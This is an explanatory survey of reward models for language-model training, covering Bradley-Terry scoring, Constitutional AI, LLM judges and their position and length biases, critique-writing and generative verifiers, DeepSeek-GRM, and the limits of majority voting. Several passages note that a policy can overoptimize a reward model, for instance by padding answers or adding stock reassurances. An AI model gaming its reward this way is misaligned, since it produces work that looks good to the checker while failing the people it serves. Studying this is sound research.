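# Generative reward models that write their own principles and critiques, and whether AI judges improve with more inference compute

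## What a reward model does and the forms its judgment can take

A reward model scores the outputs of another AI model, called the policy. Developers of large language models use the scores to train the policy to give better answers or to pick the best of several answers it has already written. A typical reward model produces only a number. Since 2025, some reward models have been language models that write evaluation criteria for the request, then critique the answers, and then score them. These written judgments can vary from one run to the next, so a developer can collect several and combine them. Researchers study whether such judges improve with more computation and whether anyone should trust what they write.

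### Why training needs a score

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a language model a good response and makes that response more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning instead works on responses the model has produced. There is no reference text to copy, so the training procedure needs a numerical score for each response. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) gives the formal aim as a policy that maximizes expected reward. When the reward arrives only at the end of a response, expected reward is the policy's average score.

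People cannot supply those numbers fast enough. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training on about 144,000 questions with 64 sampled answers each, so one full pass would need over nine million scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this problem in three steps, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers first train a language model that can follow requests, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model.

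For some tasks, a rule can replace the reward model. For example, one coding problem asks for a function that lists the values of a number sequence, and gives the first four as 1, 3, 2, 8. Two candidate functions look nearly identical, but when they are run, one returns 8 as the fourth value and the other returns 11. A rule can also check answers to mathematics problems when the final answer is known. Rule-based rewards are deterministic and have no learned parameters, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, notes that their reliability is limited by the rule's correctness and coverage. In the coding problem, a test that checked only the first three values would have passed both functions.

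For most requests, no program can fully check whether a response is good. Suppose a student asks for an expansive review for a behavioral neuroscience exam, with analogies and metaphors. A program can count the words, but it cannot check whether the metaphors help. What makes a response good also depends on the request. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *RMB* that a concise answer suits a summary but not necessarily a piece of creative writing, and that a question about violent crime calls for a firm refusal while one about self-harm also calls for care.

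Developers therefore mix methods. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model released that February, reports combining rules with two kinds of learned reward model. It describes rules as precise for anything a deterministic rule can express, and text-writing reward models as harder to exploit but more variable. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes judging creative writing with text-writing reward models that compare answers in pairs, along with automatic checks that the answer followed its instructions.

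### Turning preferences into a number

Human preference data usually consists of a prompt, an answer that people chose and an answer that they rejected. Nobody has written down how good either answer is. The standard way to get scores out of such comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each answer a score s and sets

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

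Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable. It does this by minimizing a loss, which for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer people chose. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0, the model puts the probability that people prefer A at σ(1.0), or about 0.73. If people chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If they chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. The push on the scores is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer, so it is larger if people chose B (0.73) than if they chose A (0.27).

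The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. A Bradley-Terry score therefore means nothing on its own, and a 2.0 on one prompt need not indicate the same quality as a 2.0 on another.

To build such a model, developers typically copy a language model and replace its last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with a layer called the scalar head, which outputs one number. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes this construction and notes that accuracy on some older preference sets tops out at 60 to 70% because the human annotators disagree with one another.

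### What a reward model produces, and how it scores

Two choices define a reward model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, sort the field by both.

Reward models differ first in what they produce. A scalar reward model outputs a number from a scalar head and writes no text. A semi-scalar reward model writes a critique and then outputs a number, either from a scalar head or from the probability it assigns to a particular token. A generative reward model (GRM) writes its whole judgment as text, and a short program extracts the score or preference from it. "Judge" is a looser term for any language model that evaluates by writing a verdict, including a general chatbot prompted to do so.

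The second choice is how the model scores. Pointwise scoring gives each response its own score. Pairwise scoring picks the better of two.

The neuroscience request shows the difference, because Liu and colleagues published two of their own models' outputs for it. Both candidate answers cover the course with analogies, and the reference label says the second is better. The scalar model, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, gave 0.4665 to the first and 0.3209 to the second. If those are raw Bradley-Terry scores, it preferred the wrong answer with a probability of about 54%. The generative model, DeepSeek-GRM, wrote four weighted criteria: depth of the analogies (30%), coverage of the core material (30%), clarity (20%) and engagement (20%). Its critique rated the second answer's metaphors as more creative, and it scored the first answer 8 and the second 9. In the table, these two pointwise outputs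 are real and the other four are invented to show the format.

| Output | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.4665 and 0.3209 | One number, say −0.4; the minus sign picks the second answer |
| Semi-scalar | A critique of each answer, then a number for each, say 0.41 and 0.52 | A written comparison, then the probability of the token "2", say 0.64 |
| Generative | Criteria, analysis, then "8, 9" | A written comparison ending in "Response 2 is better" |

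Liu and colleagues chose this case to show their generative model at its best, so it isn't evidence of how often each type of model gets the answer right. A developer can't tell from the scalar model's two decimals why it went wrong, but can read and dispute the criteria the generative model wrote. Those criteria may not be what produced the score, however.

Pointwise scoring gives each answer its own score, but the model's input can still contain several answers. DeepSeek-GRM received both neuroscience answers together before scoring each one, whereas a Bradley-Terry model normally scores each answer without the other in its input. Pairwise scoring is less flexible because it cannot rate a single response and requires many comparisons when there are many candidates. Finding a winner among 32 takes at least 31 comparisons, and comparing every pair takes 496. A drawback of whole-number pointwise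 scores is that they can tie. Liu and colleagues ask for integers from 1 to 10 and break ties for the top score with a random shuffle.

### Why a second opinion can differ

A scalar reward model passes text through fixed weights and returns a number. The calculation has no randomness, so the same text always gets the same score, and averaging repeated runs does not change it.

A generative reward model writes its judgment one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it produces one fixed judgment. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which are adjusted by a setting called temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable tokens even more likely to be drawn. If a model at temperature 1 would write "8" with a probability of 70% and "9" with 30%, then at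 temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 84% and 16%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding for their single judgments and a temperature of 0.5 when they sampled several.

Small differences early in the text can grow, because each token depends on those before it. A different first criterion leads to a different critique and possibly a different score. The coding problem described earlier comes from the same paper, which prints three sampled judgments of the two functions:

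- The first scored them 8 and 8, after claiming to find an error in both. The second function's formula was in fact right.
- The second gave the faulty function 5 and the correct one 9.
- The third gave them 7 and 10.

In total, the correct function scores 27 and the other scores 20. The researchers swapped the order of the two answers for the second and third judgments, so some of the variation may come from the order rather than chance.

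Voting@k combines k sampled judgments of the same responses into one result. It is one form of inference-time scaling, which means using more compute per judgment. The other is letting the model reason longer before its verdict. Semi-scalar models are an awkward case for voting because their critiques vary from sample to sample, but Liu and colleagues found that the scores that follow hardly change.

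Variation among a judge's samples makes a majority vote more accurate only on pairs where the judge is usually right. If a judge picks the right answer to a pair 60% of the time and its samples are independent, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time. On a pair where the judge is right only 40% of the time, the same vote is right about 35% of the time. The overall gain from voting therefore depends on whether the judge's errors are mostly random slips, which voting tends to correct, or consistent mistakes, which it reinforces.

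### What happens to the scores

The simplest use of a reward model, best-of-N selection, involves no training. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. More candidates raise the chance of including a good response, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) observe in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that they also raise the chance that one happens to exploit a flaw in the reward model.

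For training, much of this literature relies on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and compares responses with one another:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt.
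2. The reward model scores each one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It makes the tokens of responses with a positive result more probable, and those of responses with a negative result less so.

With scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.41. The first response gets +1.41, the middle two get 0 and the last gets −1.41. Adding a constant to all four scores would not change these results, which suits Bradley-Terry scores. If a judge gives every response a 7, the group provides no training signal, so a judge that often gives ties wastes training effort. The same algorithm can also train the judge, using the written judgment as the output and rewarding agreement with a known preference. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM this way.

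GRPO also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, usually the model that training started from. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures this drift by dividing the probability the policy gives each token it generates by the probability the reference model gives that token, then averaging the logarithms of these ratios. A token that has become twice as likely contributes ln 2, about 0.69. The algorithm multiplies the divergence by a coefficient (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*) and subtracts the result from the objective. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from a limited set of texts, and a policy that moves far from them forces it to extrapolate, as Pan and colleagues put it. This can lead to reward overoptimization, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while quality measured by a separate standard falls.

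### How researchers test reward models

The most common measure is static accuracy: how often a reward model agrees with the labels of a fixed dataset. On a pair of answers, it counts as correct if it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, so guessing gets 50%. Four tests recur in work on generative reward models:

- RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 prompts with a chosen and a rejected answer each, covering chat, deliberately tricky chat, safety and reasoning.
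- PPE Preference, from Frick and colleagues, uses 16,038 human votes between answers from 20 language models, collected on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena.
- PPE Correctness, from the same paper, asks for the correct answer over an incorrect one on problems with checkable solutions in general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following.
- RMB, from Zhou and colleagues, covers 49 scenarios of helpfulness and harmlessness, with over 18,000 pairs and a set of longer lists.

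A model gets credit for a list in RMB only if it ranks the winning response above every losing one, which is much harder than judging a single pair. GPT-4o got 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 63.9% of the lists.

The benchmarks' labels come from different sources, which affects what their scores mean. PPE Correctness uses automatic checks, while PPE Preference uses the preferences of visitors to a website. RMB's labels come from another language model, GPT-4. When Zhou and colleagues had people judge a sample of the pairs, agreement was 75.4% for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. A generative reward model that scores well on RMB may partly be matching GPT-4's preferences. RewardBench has also become easy for strong models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor on which models score about 20 points lower on average.

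Static accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which GRPO uses. It also tests a reward model on answers collected in advance, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones. Frick and colleagues argue that the ultimate test is whether the reward model leads to a good policy. That test requires a full training run for every reward model, so most published comparisons report accuracy instead.

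## 2022 to 2024: Written principles and critiques enter reward modeling

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups built the parts that generative reward models later combined: written criteria, written critiques, and scores averaged over several samples. The groups had different aims, and some were not trying to build a reward model.

### People write the principles and a model applies them

RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human preference labels, too many for anyone to read and summarize. This was one motivation for *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with 16 short principles, the "constitution", which they wrote and had a language model apply.

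In the first stage of training, a model critiqued and rewrote its own answers. The researchers took a model that was helpful but willing to assist with harmful requests and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. When asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then picked a principle at random and asked the model to critique its answer by that principle and rewrite it. The model wrote that the advice would invade the neighbor's privacy, and its new answer advised against the idea. After four such rounds per prompt, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

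The preference labels came next:

1. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to a harmful prompt.
2. A second language model received the conversation, a randomly drawn principle and the two responses, labeled (A) and (B). One principle asked which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The researchers took the probabilities that this model gave to (A) and (B) and rescaled them to sum to 1. A result of 0.8 and 0.2 became the label as it stood, with no rounding to a win for A.
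4. They trained a scalar reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons plus 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and then trained the policy against it.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistants as more harmless than assistants trained on human harm labels. Part of that gain may come from new instructions. Anthropic told these raters to prefer refusals that gave a reason over evasive ones, whereas its earlier labelers had tended to favor evasion.

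Bai and colleagues also tried letting the labeling model reason before it chose. This made larger models noticeably more accurate on 438 test comparisons, and averaging the probabilities from five samples of reasoning added a small boost. But the reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1 and made them a poor measure of the model's uncertainty. Clamping the probabilities to between 40% and 60% produced better policies.

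"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports that the model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models' rewrites scored almost as well when the models skipped the critique. With too much training, the final policy could also overoptimize its reward, adding stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts.

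The main limitation for later work was that people fixed the list of principles in advance. The researchers chose the principles in what they call an ad hoc way, all of them concerned harm, and one was picked at random for each prompt. Drawing from 16 principles gave a more robust reward model than using a single one, but no such list would include a criterion as specific as the quality of the metaphors in a neuroscience review. The principles also played no part during policy training, because the scalar reward model returned only a number. Liu and colleagues later had the reward model write new principles for each request.

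### A prompted model compares two answers

By 2023, developers were asking GPT-4 to grade chatbots, mainly because human evaluation was slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared this practice with human judgment. The judge, which had no special training, received a question and two answers, wrote an explanation, and named the better answer or declared a tie.

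The researchers collected answers from six models to 80 two-part questions and about 3,000 votes from 58 people, most of them graduate students. Excluding ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers switched places, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. These exclusions left 859 of the 1,343 votes that compared GPT-4 with people. With everything included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people, where chance would give 33%.

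Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two chatbots, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. This matters for training because GRPO compares responses from a single policy, which are often close in quality.

Zheng and colleagues then measured two biases. For position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the answers in both orders. For length bias, they took 23 answers containing a numbered list and had GPT-4 lengthen each one with a reworded copy of its list, which added no information. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version.

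| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favored whichever answer came first | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 8.7% |

The position test was deliberately hard because it compared two answers from the same model, which can be nearly indistinguishable. To counter position bias, the researchers ran the judge with the answers in both orders and counted a win only if it preferred the same answer both times. The length result is more worrying for training, since a policy could earn reward from such a judge by padding its answers.

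"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) could not establish whether AI judges favor their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but both also favored some other models, and the data were limited.

GPT-4 also made mistakes when grading math. In 20 trials on ten questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6, but it often copied the mistake from the answer it was grading. Having it solve the problem in a separate run, then showing it that solution while it graded, cut the failures to 3.

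Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong prompted judge could substitute for human evaluation. Later results narrowed that claim. On the judge benchmark *JudgeBench* (2024), a GPT-4o judge that first wrote its own reference answer scored between 50.65% and 75%, depending on the category. Judges' self-consistency also remained a research problem, which *ConsistRM* (2026) addresses through training.

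### A scalar head reads the critique

Prompted judges could generate explanations for their judgments, but they generally did worse than scalar reward models at picking the preferred response. Some researchers responded by training the judges, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists several such models from 2023, including PandaLM, JudgeLM, Prometheus and Auto-J. Other researchers kept the scalar reward model and added a critique to its input.

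*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) took its critiques from other language models, and their quality mattered a great deal. For a reward model built on LLaMA-7B, critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised all five reported scores, while critiques by the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered three of them. This setup also requires a second model whenever the reward model scores a response.

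Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, had the reward model write its own critique. Their model, CLoud, keeps the output layer that predicts tokens and adds a scalar head beside it. It reads a prompt and one response, writes a critique, and then computes a score from all three texts. They trained it in four stages:

1. They sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A far larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, chose the better one and wrote a critique of each.
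2. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model, with either 8 or 70 billion parameters, to write critiques like these.
3. They replaced the large model's critiques with new ones written by the fine-tuned model.
4. They added the scalar head and trained on the new critiques with the loss L = L_BT + λ × L_critique.

L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss, computed from scores that now also depend on the critique. L_critique is the usual text-prediction loss on the critique's tokens, included to preserve the model's ability to write critiques. λ sets the weight of L_critique.

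CLoud's average accuracy on RewardBench was higher than that of a plain scalar head trained on the same pairs, by 4.65 percentage points for the 8B model and 5.84 for the 70B. In best-of-16 selection, the win rate of its chosen answers was higher by 1.84 and 0.89 points, respectively. The 405B model that labeled the training data also judged the wins, so the win rates measure agreement with that model more than with people.

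When Ankner and colleagues skipped the third stage and trained the scalar head on the large model's critiques, average accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the 8B model and 3.03 points for the 70B model. The 8B model's loss is about one point larger than its entire advantage over a plain scalar head. Accuracy likely fell because the head was trained on one model's critiques but had to score responses using another's.

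The researchers also averaged the scores from up to 16 critiques of the same response. This helped only in RewardBench's reasoning category, by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B, and did not improve best-of-N selection. In that category, the 8B model improved consistently only on answers one or two sentences long. On longer answers, accuracy fell once the number of critiques passed eight.

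The gain from writing a single critique may not generalize either. Liu and colleagues retested the method on a 27-billion-parameter model in April 2025, and it averaged 68.7 over their four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for a scalar model and 67.8 for LLM-as-a-Judge.

### The score becomes the probability of a word

A week after CLoud, a group led from Google DeepMind published *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), which described a verifier with no scalar head. Verifiers are reward models that estimate whether a solution is correct. They were usually classifiers that returned a number, but this one answered the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" in words.

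In the simplest version, the score is the probability that the model gives to the token "Yes". In the stronger version, the model first writes a step-by-step check of the solution, called a rationale. For a problem x, a solution y and a rationale v, the score is

r(x, y) = P("Yes" | x, y, v).

Different samples contain different rationales, so the researchers drew K of them and averaged:

r_K(x, y) = (1/K) × [P("Yes" | x, y, v₁) + … + P("Yes" | x, y, v_K)].

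They used K = 32 rationales per solution by default and called this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. If three rationales led to probabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, a count would reject the solution by two to one, but the average is about 0.62. Averages also rarely tie, which helps when a system must pick one solution out of 32. The method takes considerable compute, since checking 32 solutions with 32 rationales each means writing 1,024 rationales for one problem.

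Zhang and colleagues called their models GenRM, but those that write a rationale are semi-scalar in the classification by Liu and colleagues.

Training needed rationales that reached the right verdict through sound reasoning. Filtering by verdict alone would keep some bad rationales, because a model that guesses between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. For grade-school mathematics, the researchers gave Gemini 1.0 Pro a correct reference solution while it wrote the rationales, then discarded those with a wrong verdict. They never gave the verifier this reference. They also added examples of correct solutions to the training data, which made the verifier more accurate up to a point.

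In one test problem, the written check caught an error that the classifier missed. Tim cancels a $60 cable package, then takes Netflix for $10 and a bundle of two other services that normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. The proposed solution missed the word "each", priced the bundle at $8, and concluded that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the generative verifier worked out that the bundle costs $16 and gave it 0.0015.

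On the grade-school test set GSM8K, best-of-N selection with a generative verifier raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Much of a gain like that comes from having many solutions to choose from, which any decent verifier can exploit. The comparison with a classifier is more informative, particularly on harder problems than those used in training. With verifiers trained only on grade-school problems, the results on four mathematics subjects from the exam collection MMLU were:

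| Subject | One solution, no verifier | Classifier | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The generative verifier's advantage over the classifier grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points as the subjects got harder. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, it matched the classifier's best-of-32 result with about five solutions, 6.4 times fewer. On GSM8K, averaging two rationales beat greedy decoding at all three model sizes, and averaging more kept improving performance.

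All of these tasks have answers that a program can check. Zhang and colleagues left open-ended writing to future work, along with training the verifier by reinforcement learning.

### Preferences outside the training data

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, October 2024) extended the idea to preferences. The model reads a prompt and two responses, writes its reasoning and ends with a token for the winner. The probability that response A is better is either P("A" | prompt, both responses, reasoning) or the share of sampled verdicts for A. The main results use a majority vote over 32 samples.

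The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judge pairs of responses with known preferences, then sorted its reasoning by whether the verdict was right. They compared two ways of training the model on this reasoning. STaR-SFT fine-tunes it only on the reasoning that led to right verdicts. STaR-DPO also uses the reasoning that led to wrong ones. It applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred text more probable relative to a rejected one, with right-verdict reasoning as the preferred text and wrong-verdict reasoning as the rejected text.

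STaR-DPO was much more accurate than STaR-SFT. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the general instruction dataset used for training, the untrained model got 67.75% right and STaR-SFT got 67.4%, so training on its own correct judgments brought no measurable improvement. STaR-DPO reached 73.9%, level with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. On RewardBench, whose pairs come from other sources, STaR-DPO scored 81.9%, compared with 78.9% for the best competitor that was trained on the same data but wrote no reasoning.

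A second experiment trained the models on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, coding and logic, and tested them on other reasoning problems:

| Model | Held-out UltraInteract pairs | RewardBench reasoning pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, prompted to reason | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Bradley-Terry scalar model | About 94% | Below 50% |
| STaR-DPO | 90.2% | 87.2% |

The scalar model did best on data like its training set and worse than guessing on new data, even though both tests were about reasoning. It had evidently learned something specific to UltraInteract. Training a model to write a verdict token without reasoning did not solve the problem, as it scored 70.8% on the RewardBench pairs, below the untrained judge. On RewardBench's other categories, STaR-DPO scored slightly lower than the untrained judge, at 75.0% against 78.0%.

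This was the strongest evidence of the period that written reasoning helps a reward model handle unfamiliar data. But it comes from one 8B model and two training sets, and UltraInteract is narrow enough to exaggerate a scalar model's weaknesses.

The source of the reasoning mattered here too. Mahan and colleagues told a model the right answer and had it write a justification. Training on those justifications worked well on familiar pairs, but the trained model scored lower than the untrained model on RewardBench. Training only on GPT-4's reasoning gave 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, both below the untrained model's scores. These results agree with the CLoud experiment, but Zhang and colleagues successfully trained Gemma verifiers on rationales from Gemini.

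Both generative methods selected reasoning by whether its verdict was correct, so a bad argument that reached the right answer could still count as a good example. *EnGRICH* (2026) scores critiques by how well they match the reasons people gave.

### What was still open in early 2025

Mahan and colleagues found that voting over 32 samples raised scores by 4.6 points on UltraInteract but only 1.6 on UltraFeedback, whose requests are more general. Together with the results from CLoud and the generative verifiers, this suggested that extra samples help mainly when the answer can be checked. The best counterexample is a 3.8-point gain on RewardBench for models trained on UltraFeedback, but nearly half of that benchmark's prompts test reasoning, so the gain can't show how much voting helped with ordinary requests.

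Each of these methods trained the model to give one good judgment rather than samples that are useful together, and the researchers tried voting afterwards. Liu and colleagues made this point about earlier work in April 2025, describing its gains from sampling as marginal. A month earlier, *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) had extended generative verifiers beyond mathematics and coding by using their confidence as a training reward, but its verifiers relied on reference answers, which most everyday requests don't have.

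None of these methods trained a model to choose its own criteria, either. Bai and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, Zheng and colleagues put theirs in a prompt, and the critics trained in 2024 wrote critiques without first stating any criteria.

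## April 2025: What sampling more judgments gained

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model, to write its own principles and critiques, intending to sample many judgments from it. They reasoned that each set of principles reflects one perspective on the responses, so combining many sets should give a more accurate judgment. They tested this by sampling up to 32 judgments of the same responses.

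### How DeepSeek-GRM combines its judgments

Voting@k works as follows:

1. The system shuffles the responses, so that none of them always comes first.
2. DeepSeek-GRM samples principles, a critique and a score from 1 to 10 for each response.
3. The system repeats this until it has k judgments, each with its own principles.
4. It adds up each response's scores, and the response with the highest total wins.

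In symbols, the final score of response i is S_i* = S_i,1 + S_i,2 + … + S_i,k.

Suppose a user asks for a short apology to a customer whose order arrived late. Response A is brief and accurate. Response B is longer and promises a discount that the user never mentioned, so A is better. Three invented judgments might look like this:

| Judgment | Order shown | Most important principle | Score for A | Score for B |
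|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | Brevity | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | B, A | Generosity to the customer | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | A, B | Keeping to the facts | 9 | 7 |
| Total | | | 23 | 20 |

The second judgment prefers the wrong response, but the totals favor A by three points.

Summing scores also makes the scale finer. A single judgment allows only ten possible scores for a response, while the total of 32 judgments can take any of 289 values, from 32 to 320. Ties, which waste training effort in GRPO, therefore become rarer.

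### A gain of 3.1 points or 1.1

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on four benchmarks and averaged the results:

| Judgments by DeepSeek-GRM | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, sampled | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| One, greedy decoding | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| 8 votes | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |

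(The paper's main table prints 69.0 for RMB at 32 votes. Its detailed tables print 69.7, which is the figure that fits the average.)

The published gain from 32 votes is 3.1 points, from 67.9 for one randomly sampled judgment to 71.0. But a developer running only one judgment would do better to use greedy decoding, which takes the same compute and scores 69.9. Measured from that score, eight votes gain 0.7 points and 32 votes gain 1.1. The other 2.0 points of the published gain are the difference between greedy decoding and one random sample.

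The 3.1-point figure measures only how much voting reduces the noise in this model's samples. The relevant number for deciding whether to pay for more judgments is 1.1.

That smaller gain is also uneven. The score on RewardBench rose by 2.5 points over greedy decoding, while scores on the other three benchmarks rose by 0.6 or 0.7 each. Returns also diminish quickly, with the first eight votes adding 0.7 points and the next 24 adding 0.4.

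Some of the improvement may come from shuffling the order of the responses rather than from varied principles. Zheng and colleagues found that judges can favor whichever response comes first. Shuffling tends to cancel that bias over several judgments, while a single greedy judgment uses only one order. Liu and colleagues do not separate the effect of shuffling from the effect of sampling new principles.

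A model trained without principles scored 67.5 with greedy decoding and 68.0 with eight votes, a gain of 0.5 points, compared with 0.7 for the full model. Principles improved the greedy decoding score by 2.4 points but added only 0.2 points to the gain from voting.

### Other judges gained less

Liu and colleagues ran the same test on two older methods, LLM-as-a-Judge and CLoud, which they rebuilt on the same 27B base model with compatible training data. They combined LLM-as-a-Judge's verdicts by majority vote and averaged CLoud's scores. The table also includes DeepSeek-GRM before reinforcement learning, when it had learned only by imitating written judgments that the researchers had filtered for correct verdicts.

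| Judge | Greedy | One sample | 8 votes | Gain over one sample | Gain over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Judge | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| CLoud | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-GRM before reinforcement learning | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | +2.7 | +0.7 |

The researchers attribute CLoud's small gain to how little its scores vary. They point out that in majority voting between two responses, each judgment must pick a winner and cannot show how much better the winner is. Consistent with this explanation, LLM-as-a-Judge's score with eight votes rose from 67.6 to 68.1 when they weighted the votes by the probability of the verdict token.

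They also conclude that their training method made the model benefit more from sampling. The gains over one sample support this (+2.7 against +1.5), but the gains over greedy decoding support it only weakly (+0.7 against +0.5). Reinforcement learning raised the greedy score by 1.1 points but barely changed the score of a single random sample, so much of the larger gain from voting comes from a wider gap between greedy and sampled judgments.

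Voting can also help other kinds of judges. *MR. Judge* (2025) reports a significant gain from majority voting with a model that judges answers about images, sampled at a temperature of 0.9 to get more varied judgments.

### Why voting levels off

Majority voting has a ceiling, and simple probability shows where it comes from. Let q be the chance that one sampled judgment of a particular pair is right, and treat the samples as independent. A majority of three is right if all three judgments are right or exactly two are:

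P₃(q) = q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 3q² − 2q³.

Subtracting q gives the change compared with one judgment:

P₃(q) − q = q(1 − q)(2q − 1).

The first two factors are never negative, so the change is positive when q is above one half and negative when it is below. The same holds for any larger odd number of votes. As votes accumulate, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on pairs with q above one half and wrong on pairs with q below it. Accuracy over a benchmark therefore approaches the share of pairs on which a single judgment is right more than half the time, with pairs at exactly one half counting half. Yi Liu (2026) states this limit formally in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*.

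Take a benchmark where 70% of the pairs are easy, with q = 0.8, and 30% are hard, with q = 0.3. One judgment is right on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65% of them. With more votes, the results are:

| Votes | Easy pairs right | Hard pairs right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 69.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 70.8% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| 31 | Nearly 100% | 1.0% | 70.3% |
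| No limit | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

Five votes give about 71%, which is already above the limit of 70%. Accuracy peaks at nine votes and then declines, because the easy pairs run out of room to improve while the hard ones keep getting worse. Going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the chance of a right result by

C(2n + 1, n) × [q(1 − q)]^(n+1) × (2q − 1),

where C(2n + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n + 1. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.16 for the easy pairs and 0.21 for the hard ones. Raising both to higher and higher powers makes the gains on easy pairs fade faster than the losses on hard ones.

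In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024), Chen, Davis and colleagues worked out this rise and fall for mixtures of easy and hard questions. Their formula gives 9.2 as the best number of votes in this example. They also observed the pattern when GPT-3.5 answered high-school physics questions by majority vote.

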